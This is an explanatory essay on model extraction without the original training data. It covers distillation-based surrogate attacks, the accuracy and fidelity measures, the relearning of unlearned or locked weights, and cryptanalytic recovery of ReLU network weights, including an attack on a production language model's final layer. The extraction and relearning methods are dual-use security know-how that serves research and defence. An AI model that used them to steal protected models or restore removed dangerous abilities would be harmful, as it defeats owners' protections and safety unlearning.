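# Can an attacker without the original training data rebuild a protected neural network?

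## What is protected, what the attacker lacks and what counts as rebuilding

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. Its behavior depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Good networks are expensive to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, including data, skilled labor and computing power. Owners therefore guard their networks. Some keep the weights on a server and sell answers, some release weights that work only for paying customers, and some remove a dangerous ability before they release anything.

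An attacker usually lacks the data on which the owner trained the protected network, but can still try to copy it. The attacker can make up inputs, even pure noise, send them to the network, record its outputs and train a second network to give the same outputs. Whether this rebuilds the network depends on what the owner has hidden, how much the attacker's inputs differ from the real ones, and what counts as rebuilding.

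### Weights, training and distillation

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write the work of layer $i$ as

$$f_i(a) = g_i\left(A^{(i)}a + B^{(i)}\right)$$

where $a$ is the list of numbers that arrives from the layer before, $A^{(i)}$ and $B^{(i)}$ hold the weights of the layer, and $g_i$ is a fixed, simple function. A common choice for $g_i$ is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, a last step called the softmax turns the final scores into one probability per class.

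Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. For $n$ examples and $K$ classes the usual one is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{ik}\,\log f_\theta(x_i)_k$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_i$ is an example, $y_{ik}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct class for $x_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $f_\theta(x_i)_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the correct classes. The training program repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, and changes all the weights slightly.

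Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from the weights of an already trained network. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) defines it as training those weights further on data for a new task while keeping the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers) unchanged. A network already trained on a large general dataset is called pretrained, and fine-tuning it takes far less data than training from random weights.

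In distillation, one network, the student, trains on the answers of another, the teacher, which has already been trained. In the loss above, $y_{ik}$ becomes the teacher's probability for class $k$ instead of 0 or 1. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, gives the example of a picture of a dog. A classifier that answers "dog" has also computed a probability for every other class, and a student that reproduces all these probabilities learns more from the picture than it would from the single word. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and introduced a setting called the temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, so that small differences among the wrong classes weigh more in training.

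Training a student this way usually has a harmless purpose, which is to fit the skill of a large network into one that runs on a phone. But the formula places no condition on the inputs $x_i$. Nobody has to know what they show, or whether they show anything, because the teacher supplies the labels, and it computes a full set of probabilities for television static just as it does for a photograph of a dog. This makes an attack without the original training data possible. In such an attack, the teacher is the protected network, called the target network, and the student is the attacker's network, called the surrogate.

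### Three kinds of protection

The most familiar way to protect a network is to keep its weights on a server. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers send inputs through a programming interface, typically charge for each one, and reveal neither the architecture nor the weights. A query is one input sent to the target, together with the answer it returns. The attacker has no information about the target beyond these queries. The query budget is the number of queries that the attacker can pay for or that the service allows. Some services return a soft label, which gives a probability for every class. Others return only the scores of the five most likely classes, or a hard label, which names only the top class.

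Some networks have to run on the customer's own machine, where an attacker can get at the weights. A locked network is one whose released weights work properly only with a secret key or on particular hardware. In a partly hidden network, the owner releases most of the layers and keeps the others on a server or inside a protected chip. In both cases, the attacker has much of what the owner's training run produced, but in a scrambled or incomplete form.

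The last kind of protection concerns a single ability. The owner of a language model may want to release it without its knowledge of dangerous biology, for example, or may have to delete what it learned from somebody's private records. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove such content and leave the rest unchanged. The attacker then has a complete set of working weights, but lacks the removed ability and usually the data it was learned from.

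There are two kinds of attack, depending on whether the attacker already has the target's weights. Extraction means rebuilding a network from its answers to queries. The copy, called a surrogate, starts from random or unrelated weights, so it can learn what is special about the target only from those answers. Relearning means tuning weights the attacker already holds until a blocked or removed ability returns. The unlearning literature uses the word slightly more narrowly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses it for the test in which researchers fine-tune an unlearned model and check whether the forgotten content resurfaces. Tuning the released weights of a locked network until it works without its key is similar enough to call relearning too. If a network is partly hidden, the attacker can combine the two attacks by querying the hidden layers and tuning the visible ones.

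Data serve different purposes in extraction and relearning. In extraction, the attacker uses data to query the protected network, and learns nothing about regions of input that no query reaches. In relearning, the weights may still contain the removed knowledge, and the data only help to recover it. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, reports that fine-tuning on text only loosely related to the removed content can restore some of it. Such text could not restore that content in a surrogate with random weights, however much the attacker used. Successful relearning is therefore poor evidence about whether extraction would work, and a failed extraction does not show that released weights are safe from relearning.

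### From original data to noise

In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and sorted the attackers into four grades by the data they had. The highest grade is original data, meaning the data the owner used to train the target or other samples from the same source. The second is problem-domain data, which are real data for the same task from a different source. The third is real data unrelated to the task, and the lowest is artificial inputs, which the attacker computes instead of collecting.

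The table applies the grades to two standard research tasks. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small color photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. MNLI contains sentence pairs, and the classifier has to judge whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues tried several of these query sets in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023).

| Attacker's data | Target trained on CIFAR-10 | Target trained on MNLI |
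|---|---|---|
| Original data | CIFAR-10 photographs | MNLI sentence pairs |
| Problem-domain data | Photographs of the same ten kinds of object from elsewhere | Sentence pairs for the same task from elsewhere |
| Unrelated real data | Photographs of house numbers | Sentences from Wikipedia |
| Artificial inputs | Random pixels, or pictures from an image generator | Random letters, or real words in random order |

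The boundaries between categories of attacker data are not always clear, as Oliynyk and colleagues acknowledge. If a researcher splits a dataset, trains the target on one half and gives the attacker the other, some papers would say that the attacker has no original data, because the two halves share no pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues count this as original data because both halves come from the same source. That seems right, since an outsider who could collect such a half would have most of what the owner had. Unrelated collections also tend to overlap with the task by accident. For example, a general photo library may contain a few of the target's classes. Some papers remove the overlap, while others report its size and leave it in.

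The hardest boundary to draw is the one around artificial inputs. An attack is data-free when the attacker uses only artificial inputs, but many such attacks produce them with an image generator that was trained on real photographs. A strict reading would exclude these attacks. Oliynyk and colleagues include them because the surrogate itself never trains on a real picture. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, use a similarly loose definition, under which the attacker synthesizes the queries without access to data from the target's own distribution. Both usages are workable if readers remember that "data-free" means only that the attacker collected no data, and that any amount of real data may have been used to build the attacker's tools.

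The table also omits the advantage an attacker gains by building the surrogate from a network pretrained on a large public photo collection. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that any description of what an attacker knows should include pretrained models, and that earlier work overlooked them. They also found that problem-domain data, perhaps the most realistic of the four grades for someone stealing an image classifier, had been studied the least.

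### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Accuracy is the share of real test inputs that a network classifies correctly. For a surrogate $\hat f$ and $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\hat f(x_i) = y_i\right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Fidelity compares the surrogate with the target $f$ and ignores the truth. It is the share of real test inputs on which the two give the same answer, right or wrong:

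$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\right)$$

Both formulas require real test inputs. Researchers have these because they run both the attack and the defense, but an attacker who has only noise cannot easily tell whether the surrogate is any good.

Functional equivalence, the strictest standard that queries can support, requires identical outputs on every possible input, including inputs that no user would ever send. Jagielski and colleagues show that queries can't determine the original weights, because many networks with different weights behave identically. For example, doubling the incoming weights of a neuron in a ReLU network and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged, as does reordering the neurons within a layer. An attacker who sees only behavior can at best find one of these equivalent networks. Checking the result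 is also hard. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are available, which means that no known method does it quickly for all networks.

Accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse, so a small example is worth the trouble. Two classifiers each get 90 of 100 test photographs right, and so each gets 10 wrong. Suppose that their errors fall on different photographs. On 20 photographs one classifier is right and the other wrong, and the two agree on the remaining 80. Now suppose instead that both fail on the same 10 photographs and give the same wrong answer each time. They agree on all 100. If they fail on the same 10 but one answers "cat" wherever the other answers "deer", they agree on 90. In general, for two classifiers with accuracies $a$ and $b$ that add up to at least 1, the agreement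 $F$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) uses the same arithmetic to warn against judging copies by fidelity alone. If three people independently train networks with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. By fidelity alone, the middle network would seem the better copy of the strongest, although neither is a copy. High fidelity arises partly because both networks are good at the task.

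### Right as often, wrong elsewhere

Consider a surrogate that matches the target's accuracy and makes different mistakes. Has the attacker rebuilt the target?

Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely a surrogate matches its target when the attacker lacks nothing. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothing, and gave the attacker the target's own training pictures and every detail of the training setup. The networks were about 90% accurate, so two of them could have agreed on anything from about 80 to 100 pictures in a hundred. When only the random starting weights and the random order of the batches differed, fidelity was 93.4%. When these were fixed too, leaving only tiny irregularities in the graphics chip's arithmetic, fidelity rose no higher than 93.7%. On that task, a surrogate with a fidelity in the low nineties is about as close to the target as ordinary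 training will bring it.

That figure holds for real pictures of clothing. On random pixels, networks from the same experiment agreed only about 60% of the time when all the randomness was left uncontrolled, and 66% when it was fixed. Even nearly identical networks often disagree on unusual inputs, so fidelity measured on one kind of input is a poor guide to fidelity on another.

Stanton and colleagues found a larger gap on a harder task. They trained a 56-layer image network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and distilled it into a student of identical design. The student could have matched its teacher exactly by having the same weights, but the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test pictures, even after 50,000 generated pictures were added to the training set. Adding more generated pictures increased agreement but lowered the student's accuracy, because the student had been slightly more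 accurate than its teacher and was now copying more of its errors. They got a much closer match with a small network and plenty of inputs. They trained a simple network on just 200 handwritten digits, which left it about 85% accurate, and distilled it with up to several hundred thousand digit and letter images. The student agreed with it on more than 99% of test digits. Since the teacher was wrong on about 15% of the digits, the student must have repeated nearly all of its errors.

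So a copy made by training normally makes different mistakes from the original, whatever the network's size. If "rebuild" required the same mistakes, even attackers with all the original data would mostly fail. Whether that requirement makes sense depends on the attacker's goal, which Jagielski and colleagues divide into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working classifier to use or sell, so accuracy is enough, and it doesn't matter if the copy's mistakes differ from the target's or if it makes fewer of them. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a surrogate to practice on, for instance to search for altered pictures that will fool the real service or to find out whether a certain person's record was in the training data. A surrogate that makes different mistakes from the target is less useful for this. An owner worried about competitors should therefore look at how accurate a copy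 could be, while one worried about sabotage should look at its fidelity, meaning how closely its answers would match the target's, including the wrong ones.

### What the attacker could have done alone

A harder case is a surrogate that the attacker could have trained equally well without the target. For example, an attacker who holds half of the original photographs might send them to the target, train on the answers and end up with an accurate classifier. This is nominally a successful extraction, but the attacker could have paid people to label the photographs instead.

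Shafran and colleagues build their argument on this observation. The usual reason for extracting a network, they point out, is to save money, so an attack succeeds only if it costs less than making the network honestly. They split the cost of labeled data into a price per label $p$ and a collection cost per input $c$, and require that

$$n_a\,(p_a + c_a) < n\,(p + c)$$

with the attacker's figures on the left and the owner's on the right. At Amazon's labeling price of 4 cents a picture, all of CIFAR-10 costs $2,400 to label, and they treat the pictures themselves as practically free. A data-free attack that spends 20 million queries pays off only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker with 3,000 of the original pictures, 5% of the set, could pay up to 80 cents for each answer and still break even. These sums flatter the owner's side a little, since CIFAR-10 shows cats and trucks,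 which anyone can photograph and anyone can label. Shafran and colleagues accept that medical images are another matter.

One experiment tested whether a surrogate learns anything from the target's answers that it wouldn't learn from ordinary labels. The attacker held a random share of the original training data and trained the surrogate in three ways: on the target's soft labels, on its hard labels, and on the dataset's true labels. Training on the true labels doesn't involve the target, so it shows what the attacker could do alone. On both CIFAR-10 and MNLI, the three surrogates reached nearly equal accuracy and learned at about the same speed. The target had served as a "labeling oracle", supplying labels for the attacker's data but little other information.

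If that is right, much of the published work is weaker evidence about theft than it seems. With half of the original data, the surrogate in these experiments reached 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.5% for the target. Training on the true labels instead of the target's outputs gives about the same accuracy, so the result is not good evidence of a serious leak. An experiment that gives the attacker original data also cannot show that the attacker does not need it.

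*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives evidence on the other side, though. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues trained pairs of students that differed only in their labels, one on the true labels and one on a teacher's soft labels, and varied the amount of data. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, students reached 35.4% accuracy when trained on the true labels and 60.8% when trained on the soft labels. The gain shrank to about 2 points with the whole training set. Replacing the soft labels with hard ones removed much of the advantage. Plausibly, the teacher had learned from all of the pictures, and its probabilities passed some of that information to a student trained on only a fraction of them.

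The two findings partly conflict. The number of classes may explain part of the difference, because a list of 100 probabilities can carry more information than a list of ten or three, and on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the gain with a tenth of the data was only 6 points. Lanzillotta and colleagues also tuned the temperature for each dataset, which Shafran and colleagues do not report doing for their comparison. Shafran and colleagues themselves found that soft labels helped somewhat more than hard ones when the attacker had little original data and used very different inputs for the remaining queries. The claim that the target is only a labeling device is probably too strong for an attacker with few pictures, many classes to tell apart and access to soft labels. A comparison is still needed, since Lanzillotta and colleagues could not have measured their gain without one.

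An older experiment shows how much the comparison matters. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier that its owner had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Their attacker held about 130,000 photographs, a tenth of the public ImageNet collection, which has 1,000 classes. They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the surrogate's five most likely classes. A large surrogate trained on the target's answers reached 84.8%, and the same network trained on ImageNet's own labels, without the target, reached 83.5%. Fidelity was similarly close, at 86.4% with the target's answers and 85.0% without them. Reporting only the 86.4% would have greatly overstated how much the attack copied. To guard against the same error, Stanton and colleagues distill a second student from an unrelated teacher as a control and measure how well it agrees with the first teacher. It often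 agrees almost as well as the student distilled from that teacher.

Relearning needs its own version of the comparison, and *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) supplies one for language models. The experiment uses unlearning to remove a tenth of a model's training data, then fine-tunes the model on a random part of the removed data equal to 1% of the full dataset. The baseline is a model trained only on the retained data. If the unlearned model regains the removed content faster than the baseline learns it, the content was still in the weights. If both learn it at the same rate, the attacker is teaching the model something new. For a locked network, the natural counterpart to this baseline is a fresh network trained on whatever data the attacker has.

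An attacker who has only artificial inputs cannot get labels for them without querying the target, because no labeling company can say which of ten objects appears in a square of random pixels. Working alone, this attacker can only guess, which gives 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes. If the surrogate starts from random weights, any accuracy above that level comes from the target. The objection of Shafran and colleagues is therefore strongest for attackers who hold original data and has little force for data-free ones, whose main obstacle is the number and price of the queries. If the attacker uses a pretrained surrogate or a borrowed image generator, some of the surrogate's skill comes from other people's data. Separating that contribution from the target's requires knowing what the attacker started from, and Oliynyk and colleagues found that papers often don't report whether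 the surrogate was pretrained.

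## The argument that missing data stops the attacker, and exact recovery as an objection

A target network will label anything an attacker sends, including noise. It is still natural to expect a data-free attack to fail, because the labels that a network trained on photographs gives to random pixels seem unlikely to reveal much of what it learned. Jagielski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that extraction by training is hard without natural data. They gave their own attacker real pictures and left open whether generative models could one day replace those pictures.

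The argument behind this expectation has five premises:

1. The target's answers on artificial inputs do not determine its behavior on real inputs. A method that works out how the target treats photographs from its answers to noise would refute this.
2. The attacker's inputs do not come close to real ones. This fails if an attacker without data can generate inputs that the target treats much as it treats photographs.
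3. The surrogate brings no relevant knowledge of its own. The evidence against it would be a surrogate that does much better from pretrained weights, or from the target's own starting weights, than from unrelated random ones.
4. The attacker sees only answers, never weights. This depends on how the owner deploys the network, and a leak, a locked release or a partly hidden network makes it false.
5. The query budget is too small to make up for these gaps. To refute it, someone has to train a useful surrogate on artificial inputs for less than it costs to collect and label real data.

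If all five premises are true, the attacker learns how the target responds to noise, cannot infer from this how it responds to photographs, and has no other way to find out. Each premise can be false independently of the others. If one is, the argument no longer guarantees safety, but the attacker does not necessarily get a working copy. Premise 1 is the most mathematical, and cryptographers and mathematicians have worked on it since the early 1990s.

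### A network with a secret input

For some networks premise 1 is certainly true. Take eight gray pixels, each with a whole-number brightness from 0 to 255, which makes 64 bits in all. The owner picks a secret value $s_i$ for each pixel and builds

$$t_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_i - s_i + 1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_i - s_i) + \text{ReLU}(x_i - s_i - 1)$$

This is 1 when pixel $i$ has its secret value and 0 at every other whole number. One more neuron combines the eight results:

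$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(t_1(x) + \dots + t_8(x) - 7\right)$$

The output is 1 if all eight pixels match. If any pixel is wrong, the sum is at most 7 and the output is 0. The network has 25 neurons.

Jagielski and colleagues use networks of this kind to prove that no extraction method can be efficient on every network. If the secret involves $k$ pixels with $p$ possible values each, there are $p^k$ possible secrets, and a query that returns 0 rules out only one of them. In the worst case the attacker needs about $p^k$ queries, which here is $256^8 = 2^{64}$. An attacker who sends 20 million random queries finds the secret with a probability of about

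$$\frac{2 \times 10^{7}}{2^{64}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-12}$$

or one in 920 billion. At a million queries a second, trying half of the possibilities would take nearly 300,000 years.

An attacker loses nothing by missing this one input, because a copy that always returns 0 agrees with the target on every ordinary test. The example becomes serious only if the network's useful behavior depends on the secret. Suppose the owner's cameras stamp the same eight pixel values into a corner of every picture, and the classifier answers properly only when the stamp is present and otherwise answers "cat". It may be 95% accurate on the owner's pictures, but 20 million random queries will almost certainly all return "cat". An attacker who gets hold of a few genuine pictures can spot the stamp, add it to the random queries and continue the attack.

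Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a lock by accident. An ordinary classifier uses the same weights for noise and photographs, so its answers to noise carry information about the weights and therefore about how it responds to photographs. The objection to premise 1 is that these answers are sometimes enough to recover the network exactly.

### Solving a linear model

A linear model multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in its input by a weight and adds a constant, the bias:

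$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

An input of all zeros returns $b$. An input with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere returns $w_1 + b$, and so on through the other positions. After $d+1$ queries, the attacker knows every number in the model. Other inputs also work if the $d+1$ equations are independent, meaning none follows from the rest, and random inputs practically always satisfy this. If a firm trained a linear model of house prices on a million confidential sales, an attacker could recover it by asking for the prices of a few dozen unrealistic houses, and the copy would price every real house exactly as the firm's model does.

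Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, turned this into an attack on commercial services. One of their targets was logistic regression, a two-class model that passes a linear score through a fixed curve to get a probability $p$. The curve is easy to undo,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

so each answer again gives one linear equation. Across their datasets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the recovered probabilities were off by less than a billionth. Google's minimum price at the time was 50 cents per 1,000 queries, so a copy cost less than 10 cents. On Amazon's service they recovered a digit classifier, which they had trained themselves to stand in for a victim's, with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The size of the training set has no effect on the number of queries.

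So premise 1 is false for linear and logistic models. The attacker knows the form of the function in advance, and the few unknown numbers in it determine the output for every input. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, calls any method that sets up and solves equations for the target's exact values an equation-solving attack.

### Finding the bends in a ReLU network

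Each neuron in a ReLU network adds up its weighted inputs and its bias, and is active when the total is positive and inactive otherwise. The network's output is a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches between these states, and the slope changes abruptly when one does. An input at which some neuron's total is exactly zero is called a critical point. The attack finds critical points and measures how the slope changes around them.

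Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2 + 1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2) + 5$$

The attacker knows there are two hidden neurons but none of the numbers. With $x_2$ held at 0, the output stays at 5 while $x_1$ is very negative, then follows the line $3x_1 + 8$, and later the line $x_1 + 12$. These lines meet at $x_1 = -1$ and $x_1 = 2$, so $(-1, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$ are critical points. Jagielski and colleagues calculate the location of each bend instead of closing in on it by trial and error. They measure the line on either side of it, work out where the two lines cross, and query that point to check that no other bend lies in between.

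At a critical point $x^*$, the attacker takes a small step $\epsilon$ forward and back along input $i$, written $e_i$, and computes

$$D_i = \frac{f(x^* + \epsilon e_i) - 2f(x^*) + f(x^* - \epsilon e_i)}{\epsilon}$$

Every neuron that stays in one state cancels out of this expression, leaving the switching neuron's outgoing weight times the size of its incoming weight from input $i$. At $(-1, 0)$, $D_1$ is 3 and $D_2$ is 6, so the weight from $x_2$ is twice as large as the weight from $x_1$. A step along both inputs at once gives 3. It would give 9 if the two weights had the same sign, so they are in the ratio 1 to −2. The neuron's total is zero at $(-1, 0)$, so its bias is 1. The same three measurements at $(2, 0)$ give −2, −2 and −4, so the other neuron has equal weights, and its bias is −2.

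This fixes each neuron up to scale and sign. The scale doesn't affect functional equivalence, because the outgoing weight can make up for it. The sign does matter, because $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2 + 1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_1 + 2x_2 - 1)$ bend in the same places and by the same amount but are active on opposite sides of the bend. To find the sign, the attacker calculates the input where both neurons' totals are zero, $(1, 1)$, and queries on either side of it along a line where only one total changes. The target returns 5 at $(1, 1)$, 14 at $(2, 0)$ and 5 at $(0, 2)$, so the first neuron is active on the side of $(2, 0)$, where $x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$ is positive. The target returns −1 at $(3, 2)$ and 5 at $(-1, 0)$, so the other neuron is active on the side of $(3, 2)$. The output bias is 5, and the outgoing weights are $(14-5)/3 = 3$ and $(-1-5)/3 = -2$.

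The attacker has recovered the whole function with a few dozen queries. The target and the copy both return −10 at $(10, 4)$, which the attacker never queried, and their outputs match everywhere else too.

### Peeling off the layers

Jagielski and colleagues ran this attack on networks with one hidden layer, trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Only the number of weights, and not the subject of the pictures, affected how well it worked. For digit networks with up to 50,000 weights, the copy and the target gave the same answer on all 10,000 test digits. When the same group instead trained a copy on the clothing pictures, with all the original data, their best fidelity was 93.7%.

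Deeper networks are harder because critical points from every layer appear together, and because the attacker controls only the input to the first layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treat the network as a cipher and its weights as the secret key. Their attack runs the first-layer calculation at every critical point it finds. Points that belong to the same first-layer neuron give the same weights, while points from deeper layers give results that don't match and are discarded. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate its output for any input and attack the rest of the network as a smaller one. At a typical critical point, about half of the neurons in the previous layer are at zero, so the point gives no information about the weights attached to them. The attack therefore combines several critical points to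 recover each neuron.

Finding the signs was the slowest step because, in a layer wider than the one before, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination. Each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations, so 256 neurons have $2^{256}$. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) replaced the search with a measurement. They nudge the input so that one neuron's total changes a lot and the others change little, then nudge it the opposite way. The output moves more on the side where the neuron is active, because the ReLU blocks the change on the other side. Other neurons add noise, so the method takes a vote over 200 critical points for each neuron. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, it found the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

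That experiment assumed the sizes of the weights were known, and finding them was the harder step. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating the Deep* that earlier attacks stalled at the third layer in practice. This was partly because the equations for deeper layers often contained too little independent information, and partly because the attacks sometimes mistook a neuron in a deeper layer for one in the layer they were working on. The researchers corrected both problems and, using only queries, recovered most of the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, though each layer had only eight neurons.

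Liu and colleagues' copy of one such network was accurate on 73% of the input space. Most of the failures elsewhere come from weights that the attack could not recover. A weight between two neurons affects the output only when both are active, and the attacker can read it only at a critical point where the earlier neuron is active. For some pairs, such points are rare or don't exist, although both neurons may be active together on other inputs. This problem is similar to the secret input, but it is milder and occurs naturally. Liu and colleagues measured coverage with random inputs, so the figure for real pictures could be higher or lower.

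### When the target names only the top class

The attacks above need the network's scores. With hard labels, the attacker sees only the predicted class, but can still search for the boundary where it changes. In a ReLU network this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off, so the bends reveal information about the weights. Chen, Dong and colleagues used this in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) to recover networks with up to 100,000 weights within hours on one processor core, though finding the signs still took exponential time. In 2025 a group including Carlini and Chávez-Saab published a method whose running time, they said, grows only as a power of the network's size (polynomial time). Ito, Miura and Todo disputed this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). They found that the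 work required can grow exponentially with depth, and that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack.

A year later, the same three researchers presented a complete attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). They extracted trained digit and clothing classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. For each six-layer network, they collected 400,000 points where a bend meets the class boundary. The copies gave the same label as the target on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but these inputs were random noise. The attack recovered every neuron except those that are never or almost never active, so agreement on real digits is probably high too, unless real digits activate some of the missing neurons.

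*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes sorting these points several orders of magnitude faster and extends the attack to LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s.

| Attack | Target network | Answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | One hidden layer, 12,500 weights | Scores | 150,000 queries, same label on all test digits |
| Jagielski and colleagues | One hidden layer, 100,000 weights | Scores | 1.2 million queries, same label on 99.98% of test digits |
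| Carlini and colleagues | One hidden layer, 100,480 weights | Scores | 3 million queries, largest output error about 0.00000004 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Two hidden layers, 4,020 weights | Scores | 370,000 queries, largest output error below one trillionth |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Eight hidden layers, 1.25 million weights | Scores | Signs only, with the sizes of the weights known |
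| Liu and colleagues | Eight hidden layers, about 25,000 weights | Scores | Relative error of at most 0.04% on 73% of the input space |
| Ito and colleagues | Six hidden layers, about 14,000 weights | Hard labels | Same label on over 98% of random inputs |

### The last layer of a production language model

One exact recovery has reached a commercial system of much larger size, though only its last layer. A language model ends by multiplying a list of $h$ internal numbers by a matrix, which yields a score for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. The vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens or more, and $h$ is normally several times smaller. The lists of scores therefore cannot vary freely. If $W$ is the matrix and $z(x)$ the internal list for a prompt $x$, every answer has the form

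$$\text{scores}(x) = W z(x)$$

and lies in a space of only $h$ dimensions. An attacker who collects the scores for more than $h$ random prompts can count how many of the lists are independent, and that count is $h$. The space that the lists span also gives $W$ itself, up to an unknown $h \times h$ matrix that could equally belong to the layer below.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to OpenAI's models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The service returned only the probabilities of the top few tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose, which allowed the attackers to reconstruct the complete list of scores. For under $20 they recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, and found $h$ to be 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then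 changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Random prompts were enough because the last step is linear. The method cannot recover the layers below, which hold most of what the model has learned.

### What learning theory proves

Theorems about learning networks differ greatly depending on whether the attacker receives examples or chooses them. Blum and Rivest, cited by Canales-Martínez and colleagues, showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any two-layer network of three neurons fits a given set of inputs and outputs, so the problem is hard in general even for a network this small. Their proof depends on someone else choosing inputs that make the problem hard, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who picks the inputs. In 1991, Baum gave polynomial-time learning algorithms that combine examples with chosen queries, and Daniely and Granot later did the same for exact recovery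 of certain three-layer ReLU networks.

Another theorem applies to training a surrogate. Das and colleagues, whose work Jagielski and colleagues summarize, showed that the number of examples needed to learn a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with its depth if the learner receives only noisy averages of the data. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is a learner of this kind. The theorem doesn't apply to equation solving, which compares individual answers at nearly identical inputs and so relies on information that averaging would destroy. The theorem is also weaker evidence about real targets than it may look, because it covers random weights, while a trained network computes something that gradient descent has already learned once.

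Fefferman proved in 1994 that the complete input-output behavior of a network with sigmoid neurons, which use a smooth curve in place of the ReLU, determines its architecture and weights up to trivial changes such as reordering the neurons. Sigmoid networks are analytic functions, so their exact values on any small patch of the input space, even a patch of pure noise, determine their values everywhere. Premise 1 is therefore false in principle for every sigmoid network. But an attacker would need infinitely many perfectly precise answers, and the theorem gives no usable number of queries. There is little theory about the networks that companies sell, which lie between this case and the worst case of the secret input. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current frameworks cannot quantify how extractable a model is under given constraints.

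### Equation solving and surrogate training

In both methods, the attacker sends inputs to the protected network and records its answers. In surrogate training, the attacker adjusts the surrogate's weights until it reproduces those answers, and hopes it will also be right on other kinds of inputs. In equation solving, the attacker uses the answers to solve for the protected network's weights, so any input that yields an independent equation is as useful as any other. If the weights are recovered exactly, the copy will match the original on all inputs, including photographs.

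The boundary between exact recovery and surrogate training is not perfectly sharp. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a network with 20 hidden neurons, trained on census records, and wrote its answers as equations in 2,225 unknowns. They could not solve these directly, so they fitted them by gradient descent, which amounts to surrogate training. With 11,125 random queries, the copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of real test records. With half as many queries as unknowns, it agreed on 98.2%. These results also count against premise 1, and they suggest that the attacker may not need the bends if the network is small enough.

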